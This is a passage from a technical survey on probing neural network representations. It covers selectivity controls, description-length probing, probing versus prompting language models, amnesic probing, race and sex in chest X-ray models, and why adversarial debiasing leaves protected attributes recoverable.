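The large neural network gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra flexibility helped much more with memorising than with grammar. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised the real tags too, not that it did. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably improved selectivity, but dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, did not.

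Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation at all, since knowing a language involves memorising a great deal. A more serious objection is that accuracy on random labels also depends on the representation. Hewitt and Liang found, for example, that the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random labels with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second, and they suggest that words are easier to identify from the first.

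Li and colleagues tested whether accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe by using the same random tags with a trained GPT-2 and a randomised one. Accuracy also depended on the model. With a neural-network probe, it fell from 69.6% on the trained model to 45.7% on the randomised one, and with a linear probe it fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

They also tried reading out the tags by prompting, with a learned prefix in place of a separate probe. Prompting scored 94.3% on real tags with the trained model but only 13.1% with the randomised one, so it seems to learn very little on its own. But it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the neural network and 40.8 for the linear probe. Selectivity can therefore rank methods in the wrong order, so an evaluator should also report how each method scores on a randomised model.

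Random labels also serve no purpose as a control when the data is split by person, because the split already prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising each person's label. If every person in a face collection gets a random label and nobody in the training set appears in the test photographs, no probe can beat chance. Putting the same people in both sets would make the control work again, but a high score would then also show that the representation identifies individuals, which is a privacy problem in itself.

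### Measuring how hard a property is to learn

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed 100 labelled examples and the other needed 10,000. Voita and Titov's description-length probing takes that difference into account. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a pattern that is easy to learn from the representations, she can use that pattern to shorten the message.

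In online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any compression. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make for a short message. They retrain the probe after each block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ),

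where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over all the later labels, with pᵢ(yᵢ) the probability that the latest probe gave to label i.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. With representation A, the probe gives each correct answer a probability of 0.80 after 100 examples, 0.90 after 200 and 0.94 after 400. With representation B, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80.

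| Labels sent | Bits with A | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 32 | 86 |
| 201 to 400 | 30 | 103 |
| 401 to 1,000 | 54 | 193 |
| Total | 216 | 482 |

A probe trained on all 1,000 labels might be equally accurate with either representation, but B's description length is more than twice as long because the probe learned more slowly from B.

Voita and Titov found a case where probe accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's basic word vectors, a neural-network probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, which suggests that the vectors encode the random tags better. Description length gave the opposite result, at 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated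 trained from randomised ELMo more clearly, at 192 kilobits against 294, while their accuracies differed by only 2.1 points.

The other version counts the bits needed to describe the probe's own weights, plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Training then removes parts of the probe that take more bits to describe than they save in corrections. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units when trained on the real tags, and 272 and 260 when trained on the random ones.

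Of these measures, online coding comes closest to the definition of a latent capability, which requires that a model need much less data than learning from scratch would take. The result still needs a comparison, because 192 kilobits means little without the 294 kilobits for a randomised model. Hewitt and colleagues note that the evaluator also still has to choose a kind of probe.

### Probing a model and asking it

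An evaluator can also ask a language model directly. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared probing with asking on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The task was to classify users' requests by three yes-or-no properties: whether answering requires looking something up, whether it requires calculation or other processing, and whether the user wants something changed, such as a booking made.

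They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using the model's internal numbers just before it began to answer. They chose a layer for each property on 160 validation requests and tested on 920 others. Many requests came in families of eight on one scenario, and each family stayed within a single set. The researchers also asked each model to classify the test requests itself, with the definitions and four worked examples in the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta:

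| Property | Linear probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.28% | 78.80% |
| Needs processing | 97.28% | 88.80% |
| Changes something | 99.24% | 98.04% |
| All three correct | 94.02% | 68.04% |

Across the four models, the probes got all three right for 92.50% to 94.78% of requests, compared with 54.35% to 69.46% for the models' own answers.

Much of the gap between probing the models and asking them may come from the 1,600 labelled examples, rather than from answers the models know but fail to give. Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the requests alone, without using the language models. These got all three properties right 83% to 86% of the time, so even a simple word-counting classifier did much better than Llama's own answers. Probing Llama's representations was about 8 points more accurate than the best text classifier and 26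 points more accurate than asking Llama.

A test on 220 requests written with misleading wording gives better evidence that the representations contain more than telltale words. One request, for example, mentions a report called "Current Stock" but also states the number the user wants. The Llama probes got all three properties right for 60.45% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. However, the probes scored over 30 points lower than they did on the ordinary test.

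Choo and colleagues state most of the study's limits. The probes and the models had different kinds of help, and another prompt or further training might bring out better answers from the models. All eight combinations of the properties appeared in the training data, so the results don't show that the probes would work on a combination they weren't trained on. Other AI models wrote and checked many of the requests, which could have introduced patterns that the probes relied on. The researchers did not test larger models or models that reason at length before answering. They also did not test whether the models use this information when choosing tools.

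A model's wrong answer is weak evidence that its representation lacks the relevant information, because a linear probe trained on a modest number of labelled examples may still recover it.

### When a probe fails

Low probe accuracy shows only that a particular probe, trained on a particular amount of data, failed to recover a property. Researchers have often taken it to mean that the property is absent, which Barez and colleagues list among the inappropriate uses of probing. In the temperature example, logistic regression on the raw readings would fail however many patients it learned from, even though a patient's reading is enough to tell whether they are ill. The probes used on BERT in Turkish were flexible enough, but had too little data to recover what the representation must contain.

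When a probe fails, an evaluator can narrow down the reasons. If accuracy is still rising as the probe gets more examples, the first thing to try is adding more. Probing for something that the representation certainly contains, such as the model's own training label, can reveal a mistake in the set-up. The evaluator can also train a separate network to predict the property from the raw input, which Belinkov calls a skyline. If that network succeeds, the information was in the input, and the encoder either discarded it or stored it in a form the probe couldn't read. If it fails too, the input may contain little information about the property, but that conclusion again rests on one network's failure.

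The data processing inequality guarantees that a representation contains no information about a property if the input contains none. We might be able to prove that artificial data contains none, but we can hardly ever prove it for photographs, X-rays or text. Without such a proof, a low probe score can't certify that a representation contains no information about race, or that a model trained on filtered data lacks knowledge of the subject its developer left out, because someone with a better probe or more labels may still detect what the first probe missed.

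## Does a model use everything that can be read from it?

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on the property the probe reads. A hospital might accept a disease detector whose representations reveal patients' race, as long as its diagnoses don't depend on race.

Glocker and colleagues explain the problem with crosses and circles, each either blue or orange. Every item has two features, x₁ and x₂. One task is to name its colour and the other is to name its shape, and the tasks can be related in three ways:

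- They share nothing. Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂.
- They share features but not outputs. Each task needs both x₁ and x₂ but combines them differently, so knowing an item's colour doesn't help with its shape.
- Their outputs are correlated. For example, most crosses are blue, so a network that has learned colour has largely learned shape too.

Suppose an evaluator takes a network trained on colour and trains a new last layer to read shape from it. If the tasks share nothing and the network has kept only x₁, the new layer fails. It succeeds if the tasks' outputs are correlated or if the tasks only share features, and in the second case it may be perfect. So a high score doesn't show whether the network uses shape at all to produce its colour answers.

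Glocker and colleagues ran this test on chest X-rays. A new last layer added to a disease-detection network identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC was 0.79 with a disease-detection network trained only on White patients, 0.78 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 with one that had random weights. The photograph network had never produced a diagnosis, so the disease network's identical score is not evidence that its diagnoses depend on race.

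They then tried three other methods, first resampling the test patients so that the racial groups had equal numbers and similar ages and disease rates. Before resampling, the network cleared 23% of Black patients who had something wrong with them in one hospital's data, compared with 20% of White patients. After resampling, both figures were 20%, so the gap probably came from the mix of patients. The network still found fluid around the lungs less often in affected Black patients (72%) than in affected White patients (78%).

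Next they trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the original network, which suggests that race and sex labels add little. Race was much harder to read from the original network than from this one, with an AUROC about 0.17 lower. This counts against an objection they considered, that the labels were redundant because the original network might already have been using race.

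Finally, Glocker and colleagues looked at the directions in which the disease network's representations varied most. The main direction separated healthy patients from ill ones, and racial groups were distributed similarly along it. This is fairly weak evidence that the network didn't use race, because its last layer can also use other directions. The network's scores for lung fluid also differed significantly between Black patients and the other groups, even in the resampled data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, but caution that their methods could miss weak relationships.

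### A property the task does not need

Researchers can use artificial data to make sure that a property is useless for a task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to detect whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The network got every held-out pair right, so its answers can't have depended on the c's. Yet a probe trained on the network's representations predicted whether a string contained a "c" with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always guessing the more common answer.

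Shrinking the representation made the c's harder to detect without hurting performance on the task, so spare capacity seems to be part of the explanation. The experiment did not compare the network with an untrained one, so training may just have failed to remove the c's.

Ravichander and colleagues found something similar in English, using the kind of control Belinkov describes, in which a property never varies. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. A probe for tense scored 82.8% on these networks and 82.9% on networks trained on an equal number of ordinary examples. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that all the networks started with. When the vectors started out random, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

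### Removing a property to see what changes

Amnesic probing tests for use more directly, by deleting a property from the representation and checking whether the model's output gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT's word prediction this way. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then fed the edited representation to BERT's original word-prediction layer.

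Any deletion might do some damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
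| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries accurately from the model's representations, but deleting that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of deletion.

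In this test, however, BERT was given the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. Deleting phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points, and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. So phrase boundaries seem to matter slightly when BERT has to work from context. BERT may also use them in layers before the point where the researchers deleted them.

The largest effects in the table are misleading for a different reason. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical relations by deleting 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, which would damage performance on almost any task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the tests on parts of speech and grammatical relations. With the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of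 the three cases.

They also tried two more precise methods, which delete about one direction per class. Deleting information about the 45 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 29 points with one method and 23 with the other, instead of about 80. Random deletion lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT's word prediction depends on grammatical information, but much less than the original figures suggested.

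All of these methods remove only what a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the linearly readable information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The later layers had apparently turned the remaining information back into a form that a linear probe could read. If the output doesn't change after a linear deletion, the model may still be using the property in another form.

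### Patient characteristics in chest X-rays

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger removal test in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients at one Boston hospital. They studied 24 attributes (age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 diagnoses) and 10 X-ray findings, such as an enlarged heart. Of the six frozen models in their main analysis, four were trained only on everyday images, one on biomedical images with text, and one on chest X-rays.

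For each of the 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model, they did the following:

1. Train a linear classifier to detect the finding from the representation, and record its AUROC.
2. Use linear regression to predict the representation from the attribute, and subtract that prediction. For a yes-or-no attribute, this roughly means subtracting each group's average.
3. Train a new linear classifier on what is left, and record how much the AUROC has fallen.

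| Attribute | AUROC for decoding it | Average AUROC lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Liver disease | 0.706 | under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to decode, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing heart failure made the most difference, probably because it often causes two of the findings, fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. The loss depended largely on how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding in this hospital's patients. Kim and colleagues measured that association with the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a finding in patients with and without the attribute. The odds ratio explained 51% of the variation in the losses, and how well the attribute could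 be decoded explained less than one additional percentage point.

The six models ranked the attributes almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair. That makes sense if the ranking depends more on the patients than on the models. The study shows little about how training on diagnosis changes an encoder, since most of these encoders had no such training.

Retraining the classifier in step 3 also affects what the results mean. Elazar and colleagues kept BERT's original word-prediction layer, so they tested what that layer relied on. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier, which could make up for the missing attribute by relying more on other features. A small loss therefore shows that a linear classifier can do nearly as well without race, but the first classifier may still have used it.

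After the linear removal, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, both higher than the linear probes' scores before the removal. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the method subtracts a different average depending on the patient's recorded sex or race, which can leave a trace of the label. Even so, the procedure did not remove all information about sex or race. A nonlinear classifier, or one trained together with the encoder, might use what remains.

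Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by testing five attributes with a nonlinear removal method. Sex and race still mattered least, but their effect was no longer quite zero: it was about a fifth of that of heart failure. They did not establish whether the pattern holds after fine-tuning, and they could not test the ranking of diagnoses at another hospital.

Another approach is to change the image instead of the model. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, use a generative model to produce versions of an X-ray that differ in a sensitive attribute, then test whether the diagnosis changes. This test can also detect nonlinear use of the attribute, but it depends on the generator changing nothing relevant to the disease. On synthetic data, the method flagged 96.1% of biased models and 22.0% of fair ones. If one model in ten were biased, about two-thirds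 of the flagged models would be fair.

### Are models that encode more less fair?

Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing race information made the models perform more equally across racial groups. The average gap in AUROC for detecting findings between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups was 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 after. This is only weak evidence that race information wasn't causing the gap, because the test would probably have given the same result even if it was.

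A linear classifier with weights w gives a patient with representation x the score w·x (plus a constant). Subtracting the average μ of the patient's group changes this to

w·(x − μ) = w·x − w·μ.

Every score in the group drops by the same amount, w·μ, so the order stays the same. The group's AUROC depends only on that order, so it can change only if retraining gives the classifier different weights.

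A model can use race in a harmful way that a comparison of AUROCs within groups would miss, because error rates can change when AUROC does not. Suppose a classifier gives every Black patient a slightly higher score for being healthy. The AUROC among Black patients stays the same, but with a single cut-off for everyone, the classifier will wrongly label more of them healthy.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays, using four diagnostic tasks and a range of training methods and settings. They measured how well a linear probe could decode age, race and sex from each network, and how much the rate of missed illness differed between groups. This difference tended to be larger in networks where the probe decoded the attributes better. For the five combinations of task and attribute they report,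 the correlation ranged from 0.59 for sex to 0.82 for age.

Yang and colleagues also found that networks chosen for encoding the least about patients' attributes were fairer at other hospitals than networks chosen for being fairest at the original hospital. This is a good practical reason to measure encoding, but the correlations alone don't prove that encoding causes unfairness. A training setting could affect both, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it.

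Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, deliberately varied how strongly a diagnostic network encoded age or race. They gave the network a second head that predicts the attribute, and adjusted how that head influenced the shared encoder during training, with positive settings strengthening the encoding and negative ones weakening it. For each test, they trained 125 networks, using 25 settings and five random seeds, and checked whether the networks that encoded the attribute more strongly were less fair. If so, they concluded that the networks were using the attribute as a shortcut, meaning that it made them less fair without making them much more accurate.

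| Diagnosis and attribute | Rank correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Lung fluid and age, original data | 0.22 |
| Lung fluid and age, data skewed so that patients with fluid were 11 years older | 0.67 |
| Lung fluid and age, data balanced by age | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 |
| Acne and age | 0.18 (not significant) |

The acne network encoded age and was less accurate for older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no shortcut. That conclusion is weakly supported, because the network's result of 0.18 is only slightly below the 0.22 they counted as a shortcut for lung fluid.

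The comparison between skewed and balanced data is more convincing. Among networks that predicted age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on skewed data. So networks that encode age to a similar degree can differ greatly in how unfair they are, depending on how strongly age and disease are related in the training data.

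This agrees with Kim and colleagues, who found that the association between an attribute and a finding matters much more than how well the attribute can be decoded. It also helps reconcile their results with those of Yang and colleagues. Age is associated with many chest diseases, and the evidence on it is consistent. Removing it lowered AUROC by 0.012, the third-largest loss of the 24, and it had the strongest correlation with unfairness in the 2024 study.

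The results for race are harder to reconcile, but they are compatible. Removing race made little difference to Kim and colleagues' linear classifiers, while the other two studies linked race encoding to unequal error rates. Those two studies trained their encoders on diagnosis, so the encoders could have combined race with signs of disease in ways that a linear removal would miss. They also measured a kind of unfairness that AUROC can hide. The results don't settle how much of the inequality in error rates comes from using race.

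### Information that a model ignores is still available

Evidence that a model doesn't use an attribute can reassure a hospital that the attribute isn't affecting current diagnoses, but someone could still train a new last layer to infer the attribute, as Kim and colleagues' results for sex show. Brown and colleagues also warn that encoded information may be open to misuse even when their test detects no shortcut.

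A model may also start using information it previously ignored. Brown and colleagues created their skewed dataset just by leaving out some of the X-rays, and networks trained on it became far less fair across age groups. A hospital could cause a similar change by fine-tuning a model on its own patients' data.

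## Why does adversarial training leave protected attributes behind?

Someone can exploit information that is readable from a model's representations even when the model ignores it, so a developer may want to remove it. Adversarial debiasing attempts this by training a second network, the adversary, to predict a protected attribute from the encoder's representation, while training the encoder to make that prediction fail. By the end of training, the adversary often does no better than chance, but a new probe trained on the finished representation usually does.

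### How the two networks compete

Suppose a network should classify gender without revealing race. For a photograph x with gender y and race s, let E be the encoder, C the head and A the adversary. Training adjusts the encoder and head to minimise

L(C(E(x)), y) − λ L(A(E(x)), s),

and adjusts the adversary to minimise L(A(E(x)), s). L is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that a network gave to the correct label. The first term is therefore the error on gender. The second is the adversary's error on race, and its minus sign means that the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does badly. The number λ sets how much this counts. Without the first term, the encoder could simply turn every photograph into the same numbers.

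*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced a simple way to train all three parts at once. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and moves the weight in the opposite direction. The paper's method adds a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the returning gradients by −λ, so training moves the adversary's weights to reduce the adversary's error and the encoder's weights to increase it.

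For example, suppose one encoder weight has a gradient of −0.1 for the task error and −0.3 for the adversary's error, so raising it would reduce both errors. With λ = 1, the total after reversing the adversary's gradient is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so training lowers the weight. With λ = 0.2, the total is −0.1 + 0.06 = −0.04, so training raises it.

Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a classifier trained on labelled images of one kind, such as synthetic pictures, to work on unlabelled images of another kind. Their adversary predicted which collection an image came from. Inspired by this line of work, Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, made the adversary predict a protected attribute instead. They used the method, for example, to predict income while hiding gender and to remove surnames printed over photographs of faces. They also warned that training is unstable,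 because the encoder gets only weak gradients when the adversary is too good and uninformative ones when it is too poor.

### The adversary guesses, but a fresh probe doesn't

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested the method on tweets, using a small network that reads text word by word. One task was to tell positive tweets from negative ones, with labels taken from emojis that the researchers then deleted. The other was to tell whether a tweet had mentioned another user after the mentions were deleted. The race labels came from earlier work that inferred them from users' locations and words, so they largely reflect dialect. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

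A probe predicted race with 64.5% accuracy from the representations of an encoder trained only on sentiment. After 50 passes through the training data with an adversary added, the adversary's accuracy on held-out tweets was 49.0%, which suggested that it had completely removed the information about race. But a fresh probe of the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On a further 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%.

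The results for all four pairs of task and attribute were:

| Task and attribute | Probe before adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% | Fresh probe afterwards | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 1.0 points | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 3.9 points | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 0.5 points | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
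| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 0.4 points | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth for gender. The gender and age results need some caution because they come from 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. The description of the data split does not mention keeping all of a user's tweets in the same part, so the probe may partly have recognised individuals.

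Probes can detect the attributes even in the tweets the encoder trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, and the probes still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. This rules out the explanation that the encoder hid the attributes only in its training tweets.

They also tried to strengthen the adversary by making its hidden layer larger, increasing λ, or training several adversaries at once. The table gives the fresh probe's accuracy at the best setting for each method.

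| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mentions) | Age (mentions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| λ above 1 | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

These figures make adversarial training look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the best settings, chosen after the fact. An adversary with 5,000 hidden units left age more readable (60.2%) than no adversary did. The lowest score for age, 53.2%, came with λ = 5, which cut task accuracy to 69.0%. On sentiment, the same λ reduced task accuracy to chance, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task at all.

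### Recovering what removal missed

Song and Shmatikov tried to remove the sensitive property from each of the seven networks they had examined for overlearning. Besides adversarial training, they used an information-theoretic method that maximises

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X) − λ I(Z; S).

This objective rewards information about the task label Y, and penalises information about the input X in general and the sensitive property S in particular. The numbers β and λ set the size of the penalties. Nobody can calculate these amounts of information exactly for a real network, so training uses an approximation.

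The table shows how often a fresh probe got the property right, with the change in main-task accuracy in brackets. The information-theoretic method was not applied to text.

| Property | Guessing | No removal | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 42.52% | 62.18% | 53.28% (−0.23) | 53.30% (−2.23) |
| Identity | 1.42% | 33.65% | 30.23% (−0.87) | 10.61% (−1.11) |
| Scene type | 1.37% | 31.03% | 12.56% (−0.57) | 2.29% (−1.59) |
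| Tweet author | 6.93% | 38.46% | 34.27% (−18.25) | – |
| Review author | 15.88% | 33.09% | 27.32% (−1.02) | – |
| Heads from one photo | 68.50% | 87.95% | 69.96% (−25.32) | 82.02% (−47.70) |
| Age from medical records | 16.00% | 32.52% | 32.00% (−4.17) | 26.60% (−1.70) |

Song and Shmatikov then tried to recover more of the sensitive property from the treated representations. They trained another network to predict the property directly from the inputs, then trained a single-layer network to convert each treated representation into an approximation of that network's internal activations. A probe read the property from the converted representations. After adversarial training, this conversion raised the probe's accuracy from 53.28% to 59.38% on race and from 30.23% to 40.37% on identity.

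The identity score is higher than the 33.65% the plain probe reached on the untreated representation. A conversion can't add information about a photograph that the representation lacks, so the plain probe must have missed a good deal of the information there. A fair measure of how much the adversary removed would also apply the same conversion to the untreated representation, but the paper reports no such test.

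Their conclusion that removal cannot suppress overlearned information is too strong for the scene network. The information-theoretic method cut the probe's accuracy on scene type from 31.03% to 2.29%, close to the 1.37% reported for guessing, and lowered accuracy on the indoor/outdoor task by 1.59 points. The conversion raised scene-type accuracy only to 3.10%. The reported guessing rate looks wrong, though, because the collection had 200 photographs of each of 365 scene types, so guessing should be right about 0.3% of the time. Some information about scene type therefore remained, but the method removed most of what the probe could detect without ruining the classifier.

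### The encoder only has to beat one moving opponent

Suppose the representation of a face includes a number that is +1 for one racial group and −1 for the other, and the groups are equally common. If the adversary has learned that +1 means the first group, the encoder can make it wrong every time by swapping the signs. The adversary then relearns the rule, and the encoder swaps the signs again. At some point while relearning, the adversary gives every face a 50% chance of belonging to each group, just as it would if the information had been removed. But a new probe trained on the representation at that point would still classify every face correctly.

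Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, describe this weakness mathematically. Take the uncertainty about S in bits and subtract the adversary's loss. The result, I_A, is the information that the adversary detects, and it falls short of the true information by

I(S; Z) − I_A(S; Z) = E[KL(P(S | Z) ‖ P_A(S | Z))] ≥ 0.

P(S | Z) is the true probability of each attribute value given the representation, P_A(S | Z) is the adversary's estimate, and KL measures how far the estimate is from the truth. In the example, the true information is 1 bit and the adversary detects 0 bits, so the gap is 1 bit. Adversarial training pushes I_A down, but it can do this by making the adversary's estimates worse without removing any information about the attribute.

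In early work, Ganin and Lempitsky describe the adversary's loss as a measure of the difference between two groups, provided that the adversary is the best possible one. Edwards and Storkey prove that if no classifier in a given class can use the representation to tell the groups apart, no classifier in that class can make positive decisions at different rates for the two groups. They also say that it is unrealistic to expect training to find the best adversary at every step.

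Chen and colleagues measured the gap between adversaries and fresh networks for six adversarial methods that alter motion-sensor recordings themselves instead of a network's hidden layer. The methods were meant to hide each person's gender and identity while preserving information about their activity, such as walking. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (as accurate as on the original recordings), the adversaries scored 0 to 18 for gender, and fresh networks scored 56 to 66. For identity, the adversaries scored 0 to 7, and fresh networks scored 31 to 50.

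Their own method uses no adversary. It replaces each recording with another, chosen at random according to learned probabilities. It scored 0 for both gender and identity on the same test, and it preserved activity better than any of the other six methods. A stronger probe might still find something, but the result suggests that the other methods leaked because of how they trained, not because recognising an activity requires revealing who is doing it.

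Adversarial training may also fail to remove signals carried by rare words. Elazar and Goldberg found rarer words in tweets whose race label their probes consistently got right than in tweets on which the probes disagreed. They suspect that training updates the embeddings of rare words too seldom to remove the signal. This can explain only part of the leakage, because they found that most of it came from the layer that combines the words.

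### Weak tests make removal look better

A developer who reports only the adversary's final score will usually overstate how much of the protected attribute was removed. Elazar and Goldberg criticise an earlier study of private text representations for doing this. Training a fresh probe helps, but not much if the probe is too simple. Song and Shmatikov recovered much more from adversarially trained representations than earlier researchers had with logistic regression, which is weaker than the adversary the encoder was trained to defeat.

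An attribute can also be easier to recover from several noisy versions of a representation than from one. *FairNVT* (2026) describes a method that hides attributes partly by adding random noise, and tests it with probes of up to ten hidden layers. It also gives probes the average of several noisy versions of the same representation. Averaging k versions divides the variance of the noise by k, and the attribute became easier to recover, which a test using only one version of each representation would have missed.

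### Other layers keep the information

Developers usually attach the adversary to the last representation, but anyone with the whole model can use an earlier layer instead. Song and Shmatikov tested this on the gender classifier trained on 500 people, applying adversarial training to one layer at a time. They then re-purposed each layer to recognise identity and compared the result with a network trained from scratch. The table gives the largest gain in accuracy over that network from any layer, in percentage points, with the adversary at half weight and at full weight.

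| Layer treated | Gender accuracy, half weight | Identity head start, half weight | Gender accuracy, full weight | Identity head start, full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.66 | +0.46 | −45.25 | −2.75 |
| 2 | −2.87 | +0.95 | −20.30 | −3.28 |
| 3 | −0.64 | +1.49 | −45.20 | −2.13 |
| 4 | −0.16 | +6.73 | −0.52 | +5.83 |
| 5 (last) | +0.05 | +7.42 | −0.86 | +5.59 |

Applying adversarial training to the last layer barely reduced gender accuracy, but it protected almost nothing, because the third layer still gave a head start of over 7 points. Applying it to the first layer at full weight removed the head start but cut gender accuracy to about 53.5%, the same as always guessing the more common gender.

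Treating the third layer at half weight worked much better. Performance fell by 0.64 points, and the remaining head start was only 1.49. So early layers can be protected without a large loss in performance, but the result is fragile, since doubling the weight on that layer ruined the classifier. As with age in the medical records, identity may still be readable when the head start is small.

### The attribute may be tied up with the task

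If an attribute is correlated with the task label, a representation can't hide the attribute completely and still be perfect at the task. Chen and colleagues prove an inequality which, for a single task label Y, becomes

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(Y | S).

H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the task label that remains for someone who knows the attribute. Suppose two groups of authors are the same size, and 80% of one group's tweets are positive compared with 20% of the other's. The uncertainty about whether a tweet is positive is 1 bit, and knowing the author's group reduces it to about 0.72 bits. A representation that determines whether a tweet is positive must therefore contain at least 0.28 bits of information about the author's group.

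This can't explain Elazar and Goldberg's main results. In their balanced data, race doesn't predict whether a tweet is positive, so H(Y | S) is a full bit and the inequality doesn't require any leakage. In another experiment, they skewed the mix of races between positive and negative tweets. After standard adversarial training, a fresh probe scored 60.6% at predicting race, compared with 56.0% on balanced data. They trained and tested this probe on balanced tweets, so it couldn't use sentiment as a stand-in for race. Enlarging the adversary or giving it more weight increased the leakage.

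In medical images, the protected attribute may have a real biological connection to the task. *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development* (Tohyama, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder on heart ultrasound videos from 7,169 examinations, using gradient reversal to hide sex and race, then trained separate classifiers to predict both attributes from the finished representations. Giving the adversary a low weight made no significant difference. Higher weights made sex somewhat harder to predict but badly damaged diagnosis, and no weight made race clearly harder to predict.

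Tohyama and colleagues looked closely at four heart conditions. A heavy adversary did more damage on the two where accuracy already differed clearly between groups, as we would expect if the attribute and the signs of disease were entangled. But four conditions is a small sample, and unstable training could also explain some of the damage.

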